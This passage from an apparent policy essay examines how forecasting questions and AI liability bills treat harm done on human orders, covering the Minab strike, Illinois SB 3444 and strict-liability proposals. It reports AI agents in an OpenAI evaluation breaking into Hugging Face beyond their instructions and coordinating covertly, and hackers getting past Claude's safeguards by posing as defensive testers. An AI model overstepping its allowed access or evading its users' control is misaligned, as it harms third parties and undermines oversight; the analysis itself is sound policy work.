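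OpenAI let the investigators publish thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning but, citing intellectual property, required them to paraphrase the rest. The investigators had seen far more and thought the published material left out nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had chosen to invite them. If a legal definition depends on an AI's state of mind, the developer will usually hold the best evidence and may have good reason to withhold it when its own liability is at stake.

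## Deciding whether harm done on human instructions counts

Even a complete record of an AI's reasoning may show only that it followed someone's instructions. Scrooge McDuck's series on Manifold excludes a disaster in which the AI was "correctly following orders by a human" if "we agree" that the person was "authorized" to give them. Some definitions count such disasters in full, while others exclude nearly all harm that people cause with AI on purpose. This choice determines whether the total includes wars, terrorism and crime.

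### Four orders to a dam

The previous section's example of a dam whose gates an AI system controls can illustrate what the exclusion covers. In each version of the example, the water kills 200 people downstream.

In the simplest version, the duty engineer orders the gates open because the dam is about to burst. She knows there is a village below but judges that a burst would kill far more people. The system opens the gates as she intended. She is entitled to give the order, so the deaths don't count. They wouldn't count even if her judgement was terrible, because the exclusion depends on the AI's obedience.

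Now suppose she tells the system to bring the reservoir down ten metres by morning. She expects it to stay within the usual flow limits, which she doesn't mention because any human operator would know them. The system releases most of the water in an hour. It has followed her literal words, but "correctly" presumably refers to what she meant, so the deaths count. The case is harder if two experienced operators would have read her order differently, because the mistake may be as much hers as the system's.

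Now suppose a hacker gives the order using the engineer's stolen password. He clearly isn't authorised, so the exclusion doesn't apply, but the deaths count only if the AI also showed malice, recklessness or poor judgement. If the password was correct and the order looked routine, a careful human operator would have obeyed it too. Obeying was poor judgement if the order came from another country at three in the morning and made no sense at the current water level.

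In the last version, the provincial governor, who has legal control of the dam in an emergency, orders the gates open to drown a town that supports his rival. The deaths don't count if "authorized" refers to his position, which entitles him to command the system, but they do if it refers to this particular order, since nobody is entitled to order a massacre. The full phrase, "authorized to give those orders", slightly favors the second reading, but the criteria include nothing about legality.

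A soldier has a narrower excuse under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. Orders excuse a war crime only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A human operator who knowingly drowned the town would have no defence. If authority depends on position alone, McDuck's exclusion gives a machine a broader excuse than a person would have.

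That may be acceptable, since a court decides whom to punish, while McDuck's question is meant to measure how AI behaves. The massacre is mostly evidence about the governor, but it also tells us something about the system, because a human crew might have refused the order.

### Whose authority, and over what

The words "we agree" are hard to apply in wars and coups because the criteria don't specify whose agreement matters. Each side in a war accepts its own commanders and rejects the enemy's, and after a coup two people may both claim to be president. Read literally, the criteria exclude deaths only where people agree about the authority, so a real dispute over who was in charge is a reason to count the disaster.

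Authority over the AI is also different from authority over whatever it harms. Someone who pays for a chatbot may ask it to write software but has no authority to make it break into a bank. If a subscription were enough for the exclusion to apply, it would cover most crimes people commit with AI, which can't be what McDuck intended.

Most instructions to AI agents specify a result but not a method. The chemical plant manager who told her agent only to keep output up did not order it to silence an alarm. A vaguer instruction leaves more of the method to the AI, which weakens the excuse that it was following orders.

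### What OpenAI's instructions allowed

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a case of AI agents exceeding their orders. The instructions named the weakness that each agent should use and, according to Wijk and colleagues, warned that any other approach would fail the exercise. An agent therefore had permission to attack one program by one route, but not to break into another company's servers or use strangers' passwords. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises.

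On 27 June, two weeks before the main attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to agents in an earlier run of the same evaluation, which were using an internal service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Leaving it running is at most evidence of carelessness at OpenAI. Someone defending the agents could argue that it implied approval, but it was not an order to attack another company.

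Many of the agents did receive orders, but from other agents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments. By the investigators' automated count, 25 of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour gave a direct assignment or a division of labour as one of their reasons. Agents asked the group for consent before some risky steps and could veto each other's plans. By the last day they were signing messages cryptographically to stop impersonation, and one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Wijk and colleagues thought agents may have treated such messages as instructions. One researcher told them that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this.

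McDuck's exclusion requires an order "by a human", so none of this would excuse the agents. This requirement will matter more as companies use agents to direct other agents. An agent is still following a person's order if a dozen other agents passed it along faithfully, but if one of them invented the assignment, the agent that carries it out has no authorised instruction, however official the message looks.

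A bill in Congress comes close to treating testing as authorisation. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of AI evading human control. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, developers would have to report events such as ten or more deaths or a loss of control, but only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The July attack began in a structured test, so a developer could argue that it need not report a similar one. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain the gap. Exempting only events whose effects stay inside the test would close it.

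### How other forecasting questions treat orders

Metaculus's two questions on AI malfunction exclude any disaster that a human ordered the AI to cause, whether or not the human had authority. The hacker's flood therefore doesn't count, although it might under McDuck's wording. A disaster caused by the engineer's misunderstood order could still count, because she neither asked for nor expected it.

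Oleg Eterevsky, who wrote the Manifold question about $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths, looks instead at who did the planning. A reader asked whether a disaster would count if someone had told the AI to cause it. Eterevsky replied that it would if the human specified no details, but not if the AI was something like a "research assistant" without overall control. By this rule the governor's flood doesn't count, because he chose the method himself. The flood would count if he had told an agent to get rid of the town and the agent had thought of using the dam.

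If terrorists built a bomb with ChatGPT's help, Eterevsky would count the explosion if ChatGPT had invented a new type of bomb that made it much bigger, but not if the terrorists could have followed a manual. This fits poorly with the planning rule, because a chatbot that invents a bomb for people who choose the target, place and time is still a research assistant. The two answers are consistent only if harm can count when an AI supplies either the plan or the decisive means.

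He would also resolve the question as a "clear YES" if an AI caused a disaster because people skipped the checks that their contract required. Metaculus excludes disasters that result from human negligence, so the two questions could resolve in opposite ways after the same accident.

The widest exclusion is in Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* It leaves out deaths from human decisions in which AI is "merely" a tool or assistant, and gives war as an example. This is easy to apply to a missile that hits the target its commander chose. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a swarm of drones that ignores an order to return and attacks a city, because the drones are no longer just a tool but the deaths still occur in a war.

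At the other extreme, a Manifold question on whether AI will cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030 counts harm from misuse and armed conflict as well as from the AI's own decisions. All four floods would qualify if they were large enough.

### California's rules on supervision and federal activity

SB 53 has no general rule about harm done on human instructions. In the text on AGORA, expert-level help with a listed weapon can count no matter who asks for it, whether a terrorist or a scientist with all the required permits. Cyberattacks and the four named crimes count only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision.

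The supervision condition makes sense for an honest operator, because a person who watches an agent and approves each step has taken over much of the responsibility. But the text doesn't require the supervisor to have good intentions. If a gang leader supervises an agent as it breaks into hospitals, the attack may fall outside the definition, whereas it would be covered if he gave the agent a list of hospitals and left it to work alone. A court could avoid this result by deciding that oversight is meaningful only if it is meant to prevent harm, though that would stretch the ordinary sense of the word. The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap by covering help with cyber weapons.

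California also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The exclusion matters most for agencies whose ordinary work resembles the acts on the list, such as nuclear weapons laboratories and military hacking units. Without it, a developer whose model helped design a warhead for the government might have to assess and report that work as a catastrophic risk.

SB 53's exclusion is narrower than McDuck's because it doesn't cover a state police force, a private company acting for itself or an ally's army. It is also wider in one way, since McDuck excuses an AI only if it follows its orders correctly, and SB 53 has no such requirement. If a federal laboratory lawfully used a model to study a pathogen and the model's bad advice let the pathogen escape, the developer could argue that the risk came from a lawful federal activity.

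SB 53 doesn't specify whether "lawful" includes international law. Because the law concerns risks, a developer may also have to judge whether an operation is lawful before it happens, probably without access to the classified details.

### A hacking campaign that relied on Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped an espionage operation that used its Claude model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) treats the operation as misuse. The company attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber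 campaign* (2025).

According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by convincing it that they were a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. All these details come from Anthropic, which had the records but also had an interest in how the incident was portrayed.

Suppose a similar group used the same trick to shut down hospitals, and 200 patients died. The hackers might have had orders from their own government, but most people elsewhere wouldn't agree that this authorised the attack, so McDuck's exclusion wouldn't apply. The remaining questions would be whether Claude showed poor judgement in believing strangers who wanted to test some 30 organisations, which seems likely, and whether it was the main cause of the deaths, which is more doubtful because the people who decided to attack hospitals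 are an obvious alternative.

The 80 to 90% figure is of limited use under Eterevsky's rule because it measures Claude's share of the work, not of the planning. If the hackers chose the targets and Claude worked out how to get in, the case falls between his two examples, and he might resolve it as N/A. Under SB 53, the result would depend on whether the 10 to 20% done by humans amounted to meaningful supervision.

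### The bombing of a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one American missile had struck the school, but that the government had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings. A preliminary military inquiry had already concluded that the United States was responsible, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Intercept gives a toll of at least 175, most of them children, while a United Nations mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

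AI certainly had a part in the wider campaign. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and suggests targets (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Reports that old data contributed to the strike on the school are also fairly consistent. Two sources told Reuters (2026) this in March, and *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military's record of it had not.

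AI's role in this strike is still disputed. In March, according to Futurism, the New York Times reported that officers had created the coordinates from outdated data and that the military was checking whether any AI model was to blame. Officials told the paper that the strike was due to human error regardless of what the inquiry found. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, repeats that list, but its headline goes well beyond it. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon still hadn't published its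 inquiry by then.

Both death tolls exceed the lowest threshold in McDuck's series and the thresholds in SB 53 and the lower Metaculus question. McDuck's exclusion fits this event badly because it concerns an AI that obeys a person, whereas in Minab a person may have accepted an AI's suggestion. If Maven proposed the school because its records were out of date, one forecaster could say that it correctly did what the officers had asked, and another that failing to check a recent image was poor judgement. It is also doubtful that the AI was the main cause, because the record was old and people approved the target.

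Eterevsky's list of qualifying events includes a strike by AI-led military hardware that its operators did not intend, provided it wouldn't have happened under manual direction. The officers meant to hit the site but presumably not a school. The AI made a difference if analysts working by hand would have looked at new images and seen a playground, but not if they would have used the same old record. Even then, it isn't clear that a missile aimed at a target from a list is "AI-lead".

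The strike's legality is also contested, since the UN mission found grounds to believe it was a war crime. This probably doesn't matter under SB 53, because ordinary missiles aren't among the weapons on California's list, nobody has reported that a model evaded control, and a strike that a human approved had some supervision. The federal exclusion would matter if an AI had chosen and attacked the school by itself.

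The table ignores the size thresholds:

| Rule | The hacking method, used to shut down hospitals | The Minab strike |
|---|---|---|
| McDuck's series | Counts if the AI was the main cause | Doubtful, mainly because of the old data |
| Metaculus's malfunction questions | Does not count, because people ordered the attack | Probably does not count |
| Eterevsky's question | Depends on who planned it; possibly N/A | Probably does not count, unless manual targeting would have spared the school |
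| Rogue-AI question | Does not count if the AI was a tool | Does not count |
| Question on a million deaths or $100 billion | Counts | Counts if the deaths are attributable to AI |
| SB 53 | Depends on how closely the hackers supervised | Probably does not count |

### Accident, misuse and structure

People who study AI risk typically separate accidents, where harm comes from a system behaving in a way nobody intended, from misuse, where harm comes from a person using a system for a bad end. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that this division is incomplete because it focuses on the last step before the harm. They added *structure*, meaning the way a technology changes the pressures and incentives around people. For example, better sensors and data analysis might let one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles. The second country could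 then have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even though no system had failed and nobody had set out to misuse one.

McDuck's series mainly captures accidents and misuse by people without authority, provided the AI also behaved badly. It can hardly capture structural harm, because there may be no bad act by an AI. The deaths in Minab could belong to any of the three groups. They were an accident if Maven made an error, misuse if the strike was a crime, and partly structural if staffing cuts and the pace of an AI-assisted campaign left nobody with time to look at the target.

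Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale risks by accountability. They consider whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and whether they did it deliberately. This produces six types:

- *Diffusion of responsibility*: many people's systems interact, and nobody in particular is responsible for the result.
- *Bigger than expected*: a system that its makers thought would have little effect turns out to have a large one, as when it escapes from a laboratory.
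- *Worse than expected*: its makers wanted a large effect but were wrong about whether it would be good.
- *Willful indifference*: they knew about the harm and accepted it as a side effect of something else, such as profit.
- *Criminal weaponization*: criminals use AI to do harm on purpose.
- *State weaponization*: governments deploy AI in war or law enforcement.

This scheme helps show what each forecasting rule excludes. The rogue-AI question excludes both kinds of weaponization and most willful indifference. McDuck excludes most state weaponization, since governments usually have authority over their own systems, but may still count criminal weaponization. A group of hackers working for a state is hard to classify under either scheme, because its work is a crime in the countries it attacks but may be official business at home.

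### Whether to leave instructed harm out

Excluding harm done on authorised orders keeps a forecast about AI from becoming a forecast about war. If most large armies use AI to choose targets by 2035, almost any major war will meet a broad definition, and the forecast will mostly depend on the chance of a war. A Yes would then be weak evidence about whether AI systems do what people want, which many forecasters care about most. The two kinds of harm also need different remedies, since better training might prevent an AI from misreading orders but would not stop a general from giving harmful ones.

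The drawback is that the exclusion may remove most of the harm. Nobody knows the proportions, but a person who wants to kill many people will look for the most harmful way to use an AI, whereas an accident would be that harmful only by chance. Under McDuck's wording, a decade in which AI-directed wars killed five million people could be counted as having no AI disasters, which would mislead anyone who had read only the questions' titles.

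Excluding harm done on human orders also distorts the count. As developers get better at making AI follow orders, fewer disasters will qualify, even if the number of deaths stays the same or rises. In the extreme case, a dictator with perfectly obedient machines could kill a tenth of his population, and none of the deaths would count if people accepted his right to command the machines. He would also need far fewer willing soldiers than past dictators did.

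Excluding harm done on human instructions from a forecasting question is defensible if a companion question counts that harm, so that readers can compare the two. There is less reason to exclude misuse from a statute that makes developers assess risks, because developers can test what their models would do for a criminal and train them to refuse.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

A narrower exclusion would apply only to orders that a human subordinate could lawfully have obeyed. It would still excuse a system that followed the engineer's order to save the dam, but not one that followed the governor's order to drown the town. The exclusion depends on the idea that an AI ought to refuse some orders, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) defend in *Law-Following AI*.

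O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law, even when the person in charge tells them otherwise. They call an agent that is loyal to its user and indifferent to the law an "AI henchman". Human employees and officials have legal duties that a boss can't cancel, and some refuse illegal orders, resign or testify. A government that replaced those people with henchmen would lose that check on its crimes. They think the law could place duties on AI agents without treating them as persons or giving them rights.

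Giving AI agents their own legal duties is hard to reconcile with Ayres and Balkin's view, described in the previous section, that the law should hold the people who design and use AI systems responsible. A company might cite its agent's duties to try to shift the blame onto a machine that can't pay damages or go to prison. The two positions are compatible only if the agent's duties are in addition to the company's.

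Laws are also often unclear. Lawyers may argue for months about whether a strike was proportionate, while an agent might have seconds to decide. Requiring the agent to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, as military law does, would remove many of the hard cases, but it would also let the agent obey in most of them. A bad government can also change the law. If the governor's parliament legalised flooding rebel towns, an agent that followed only local law would open the gates.

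Some people will also object that a machine is harder to control if it decides which orders to obey. That depends largely on what it does after it refuses. If the dam system declines to open the gates and does nothing else, the governor can still switch it off and send a person to open them. If it changes the passwords to keep him out, it is evading the control of its user, which is one of the acts on the list in California's SB 53. The law doesn't define "user" or make an exception for a good motive.

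Deception is probably the most serious practical problem. The hackers in 2025 told Claude a story in which the work was legal, rather than asking it to ignore the law. If the governor falsely tells the dam system that everyone has left the town, a law-following system may open the gates without intending to break any law. The deaths would then count under a narrower exclusion only if the system showed poor judgement in believing him.

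## Choosing the fault required of the developer

If the governor's lie fools the dam system and the town drowns, the survivors will probably sue the company that built the system, because the system has no money and the governor may be out of reach. Their case will depend more on what the company knew about such tricks and did to prevent them than on how well the system judged the governor's story. The outcome alone doesn't show how careful a developer was, because a careful developer can release a model that later does something terrible, and a careless one can be lucky for years.

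A legislature can therefore use one test, of the AI's conduct, to define a catastrophe and another, of the developer's conduct, to determine whether the developer is liable. In Illinois's SB 3444, the definition of critical harm includes a test of whether the AI's conduct would be a crime if a human had done it, and the liability rule protects a developer that did not "intentionally or recklessly cause" the harm.

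### The protection in SB 3444

To qualify under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the developer must also have published a transparency report on each new model and a safety and security protocol. The protocol summarises how the company tests for critical harm, reduces that risk and protects unreleased models from theft. The transparency report includes a summary of the test results. The developer must have followed the protocol before releasing the model.

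These conditions are easy to meet. The protocol must explain "whether and how" the developer will use outside evaluators, so a company can write that it won't use any. The duty to follow the protocol covers only the period before release, so a developer that promised to monitor its model for critical harm could dismiss the monitoring team a week after release and still meet this condition, although a court might consider the dismissal reckless.

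A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework is also enough. California's SB 53 probably fits that description, so the largest developers might gain the protection in Illinois without writing anything new.

The European and federal routes may unintentionally give reckless developers a defense. A developer that takes either route is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains both the publishing requirements and the exception for recklessness. A defendant could argue that its agreement with a federal agency satisfies both. A court would probably reject this argument, since signing an agreement doesn't stop a developer from being reckless, but a redraft could easily remove the doubt. The bill also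 doesn't define "recklessly" or specify which side has to prove it.

OpenAI supported the bill. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that the company believed the approach makes serious harm less likely while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also hoped state laws would shape a national framework. A supporter could add that one jury, judging with hindsight, might bankrupt a developer that had followed best practice at the time.

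Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of U.S. state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates, because a reckless developer would remain liable, as would any developer whose model caused a smaller harm. But ordinary law lets victims sue a company for negligence, and the bill would take that claim away in the worst cases.

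Two law professors who spoke to Munis objected to the standard itself. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter under the law on highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, but proving it still requires evidence of what people inside the company knew. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a weak requirement.

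Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261. It would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and it would create a system for reporting incidents. It would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The two bills differ in which harms get special liability rules and in how much they favour the developer.

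Experts told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times before returning it to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless the legislature passes it first. The law Illinois enacted in summer 2026, SB 315, was a third bill.

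### Four standards and one safety measure

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. Spending $20 million on more testing would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss from $50 million to $25 million. A developer that cared as much about other people's losses as its own would pay for the testing, because the $25 million reduction is more than the testing costs.

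Whether a profit-seeking developer pays depends on the liability rule. The table shows what it should expect to pay victims under four rules, assuming that it can afford the full $50 billion and that victims can prove their case:

| Standard | Never looked for the risk | Knew the risk and skipped the testing | Did the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Recklessness | Nothing | $50 million, if skipping it was a gross deviation from proper care | Nothing |
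| Negligence | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| Strict liability | $50 million | $50 million | $25 million |

A rule that requires the developer to have intended the harm has almost no effect, because AI companies don't want their products to cause disasters. It would matter only if someone at the company meant to cause it.

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a merely careless developer expects to pay nothing. The rule also gives a developer a reason not to investigate. An engineer who writes a memo estimating the danger at 1 in 1,000 creates evidence that could make the company liable, whereas a company that never investigated can say it didn't know. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and SB 3444's requirement to publish test results makes it harder to remain ignorant. But even the company with the memo might escape liability. The expected benefit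 of testing exceeded its cost by only $5 million, so skipping it may not have been a *gross* deviation from proper care. If the testing had cost $1 million, skipping it would look much worse.

Negligence law requires the developer to compare a precaution's costs and benefits. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote, in a case about a runaway barge, that a person is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the loss multiplied by its probability. The relevant figure here is the reduction in expected loss, which is $25 million, so omitting a $20 million precaution is negligent even if nobody at the company thought about it.

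Proving the case may still be hard. Victims normally have to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented their injury. If testing would have halved the chance of a disaster, the probability that it would have prevented the injury is only 50 percent, so the victims would lose without further evidence about how the disaster happened. They also need to know which tests the developer could have run, and the company holds most of that information.

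Under strict liability, nobody has to prove carelessness, so the developer also pays for disasters that happen despite the testing. This affects whether it should release the model. Suppose the release would earn the developer $15 million after its safety costs and benefit nobody else. It would also create $25 million of expected harm, so the world would be better off without it. Under negligence, the developer would do the testing, release the model and owe nothing for the remaining harm. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $10 million from the release, so it would not release the model.

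### When the developer cannot pay

If the developer has only $10 billion to lose, it can ignore the other $40 billion of damage. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $10 million without the testing and $5 million with it. The testing costs $20 million, so it is a bad investment for shareholders, although it is still a good one for society as a whole. It pays for itself only if the developer has at least $40 billion to lose.

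A negligence rule does a little better in this example. The testing removes the developer's liability instead of halving it, so the developer has reason to test once it has $20 billion to lose. With $10 billion to lose, it still saves money by skipping the testing.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts charge the developer for part of that risk while the company can still pay. They would use punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's own loss. Courts ordinarily reserve these for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct. Weil would drop that requirement because the purpose is to make the developer take account of a risk, and a company can create a very large risk without malice.

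Suppose the flaw that might cause the $50 billion disaster also has a 1-in-50 chance of causing an accident that does $10 million of harm, and the testing would halve both chances. The developer with $10 billion would leave $40 billion of the disaster's harm unpaid, an expected shortfall of $40 million. A court could recover that shortfall by adding $2 billion in punitive damages to the smaller accident, since one fiftieth of $2 billion is $40 million. The testing would then save the developer $20 million in expected punitive damages, on top of the $5 million it would save anyway. The developer would do the testing because it costs less than the $25 million total.

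Some people will find it unfair to punish a company that was only careless, or not even that. This is partly because of the word "punitive", but the payment works more like a price for exposing other people to danger. Still, a $2 billion bill for a $10 million accident would shock a developer. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards more than about nine times the victim's loss will satisfy the Constitution, and this one is 200 times the loss. A defender of the payment could answer that the Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct might have caused, and $2 billion is small compared with a possible harm of $50 billion. That answer may not persuade a court when the larger harm had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

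Estimating that probability is a bigger problem. If the true chance of the disaster was 1 in 10,000, the right award is $200 million, not $2 billion. Experts disagree about AI risk by much more than a factor of ten, and a jury would have to choose between them. Weil's defenders can fairly reply that a regulator deciding which tests to require needs the same estimate, and that awarding nothing treats the probability as zero.

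The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. If a model behaves well until it can do enormous damage, a court would never get the chance to act, and an engineered pandemic may have no smaller version. Weil also suggested requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would want to see the test results before setting its price, so the developer would pay for some of the risk through its premiums even if no accident happened. But few insurers would cover $50 billion.

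### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause. It classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category for which courts have long imposed strict liability on work such as blasting.

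Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that the model had intentions of its own. Evidence about the AI's state of mind, which can decide how a forecasting question resolves, therefore could not excuse the developer. Ayres and Balkin likewise hold that companies shouldn't escape responsibility by having a program do the work. A companion product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) has a similar rule but also covers distributors and deployers.

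Under the bill, all the frontier developers that contributed to a harmful model would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave them to divide it. A company that controls a developer's day-to-day decisions would also count as a developer. This reduces the problem of the firm with $10 billion, because victims could collect from a rich parent company that controls a subsidiary too poor to pay. The problem remains in part, because the bill doesn't require insurance and passive investors stay protected. Companies that merely use or host the model would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue them under other laws.

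A single event can meet the threshold of 100 deaths, as can the total over twelve months from all of a developer's models. If a frontier model ran the drug-dosing system in the earlier example, the system's 104 deaths in a year would qualify. Like the rules for counting losses compared earlier, the bill doesn't subtract the lives a system saves.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) gives two main reasons for the rule. Some risk remains even with safeguards, as it does with explosives, and victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is "locked inside" a few laboratories. The second reason seems stronger to me in one respect, because it holds even for people who think careful developers could make AI quite safe.

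Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, argues similarly that the standard would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking the profits.

The comparison with blasting is imperfect because a blasting company sets off its own explosives, whereas a developer supplies a general tool to millions of people who decide how to use it. Courts have mostly declined to hold sellers of dynamite strictly liable for damage their buyers cause. They also hesitate to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is in common use, as AI now is. A legislature can override both rules, but the reasons for them remain. Those reasons are strongest when a criminal uses deception to get past a model's strong safeguards, and weakest when a model attacks someone without being instructed to.

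Strict liability could also discourage useful products. The developer of a model that helps thousands of scientists receives only part of the benefit, but it would pay for all the catastrophic harm. If the model brought its developer $10 million and everyone else $100 million, with an expected harm of $25 million, strict liability could stop its release even though the total benefit exceeds the expected harm. Supporters of strict liability can reply that makers of drugs and aircraft face the same problem and already pay for some accidents, and that a government can subsidise research without exposing strangers to uncompensated risks.

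The bill's rule on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is likely to be especially contentious. A developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model for five years after releasing it. Because the developer can't recall copies or monitor their use, it can only take reliable precautions before release. The rule gives it a good reason to do so, but might lead a small developer never to publish its weights.

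### The federal bills

Several liability proposals in Congress set different standards of fault. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, and the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) lists it under the Judiciary Committee. The bill would let people sue over AI systems as they sue over other products. Hawley's office announced it in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), where he compared an AI system to a defective toy car that injures a child.

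The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* combines two of the four standards. A developer is liable for negligence if it fails to take reasonable care over the design or warnings. It is also strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if it took all possible care. The Act defines "design" to include unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer couldn't easily argue that its model's surprising behaviour wasn't part of the design. The Act has no severity threshold, and one injured person can sue.

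Strict liability for defects is narrower than the Future of Life Institute's rule, because the victim still has to show that the product was defective. In the $50 billion example, a model released without the extra testing might well be defective, but one that passed every reasonable test and still caused the disaster might not be, and then the developer would owe nothing. The Act does let courts infer a defect from the circumstances when defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. It also treats safety rules differently than SB 3444 does, because a court may consider a developer's compliance with them, but compliance doesn't rule out a defect.

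The break-in at Hugging Face gave Congress a new reason to consider liability. On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability at the hearing, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The next day, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

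News reports describe its standard differently. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is the language of negligence. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for strict liability. A developer that never looked for the risk would be liable under the second description but not the first. Under the third, it would be liable even if it had looked and installed good safeguards.

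The bill's status was also unclear. Graham (2026) wrote on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote a day later in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to introduce it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, followed on 7 October with a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by AI agents. An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate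 Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing American law covers rogue agents. At the hearing, several Republicans worried more about falling behind China. Their concern is a reason to avoid any costly standard, but it counts least against recklessness, because a company can avoid being reckless fairly cheaply by acting on dangers it already knows about.

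### Hacking without a human hacker

Criminal liability is harder to apply to AI agents than civil liability. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not consider a charge under current law for such hacks by AI agents. No human at the AI companies had told the agents to break into anything.

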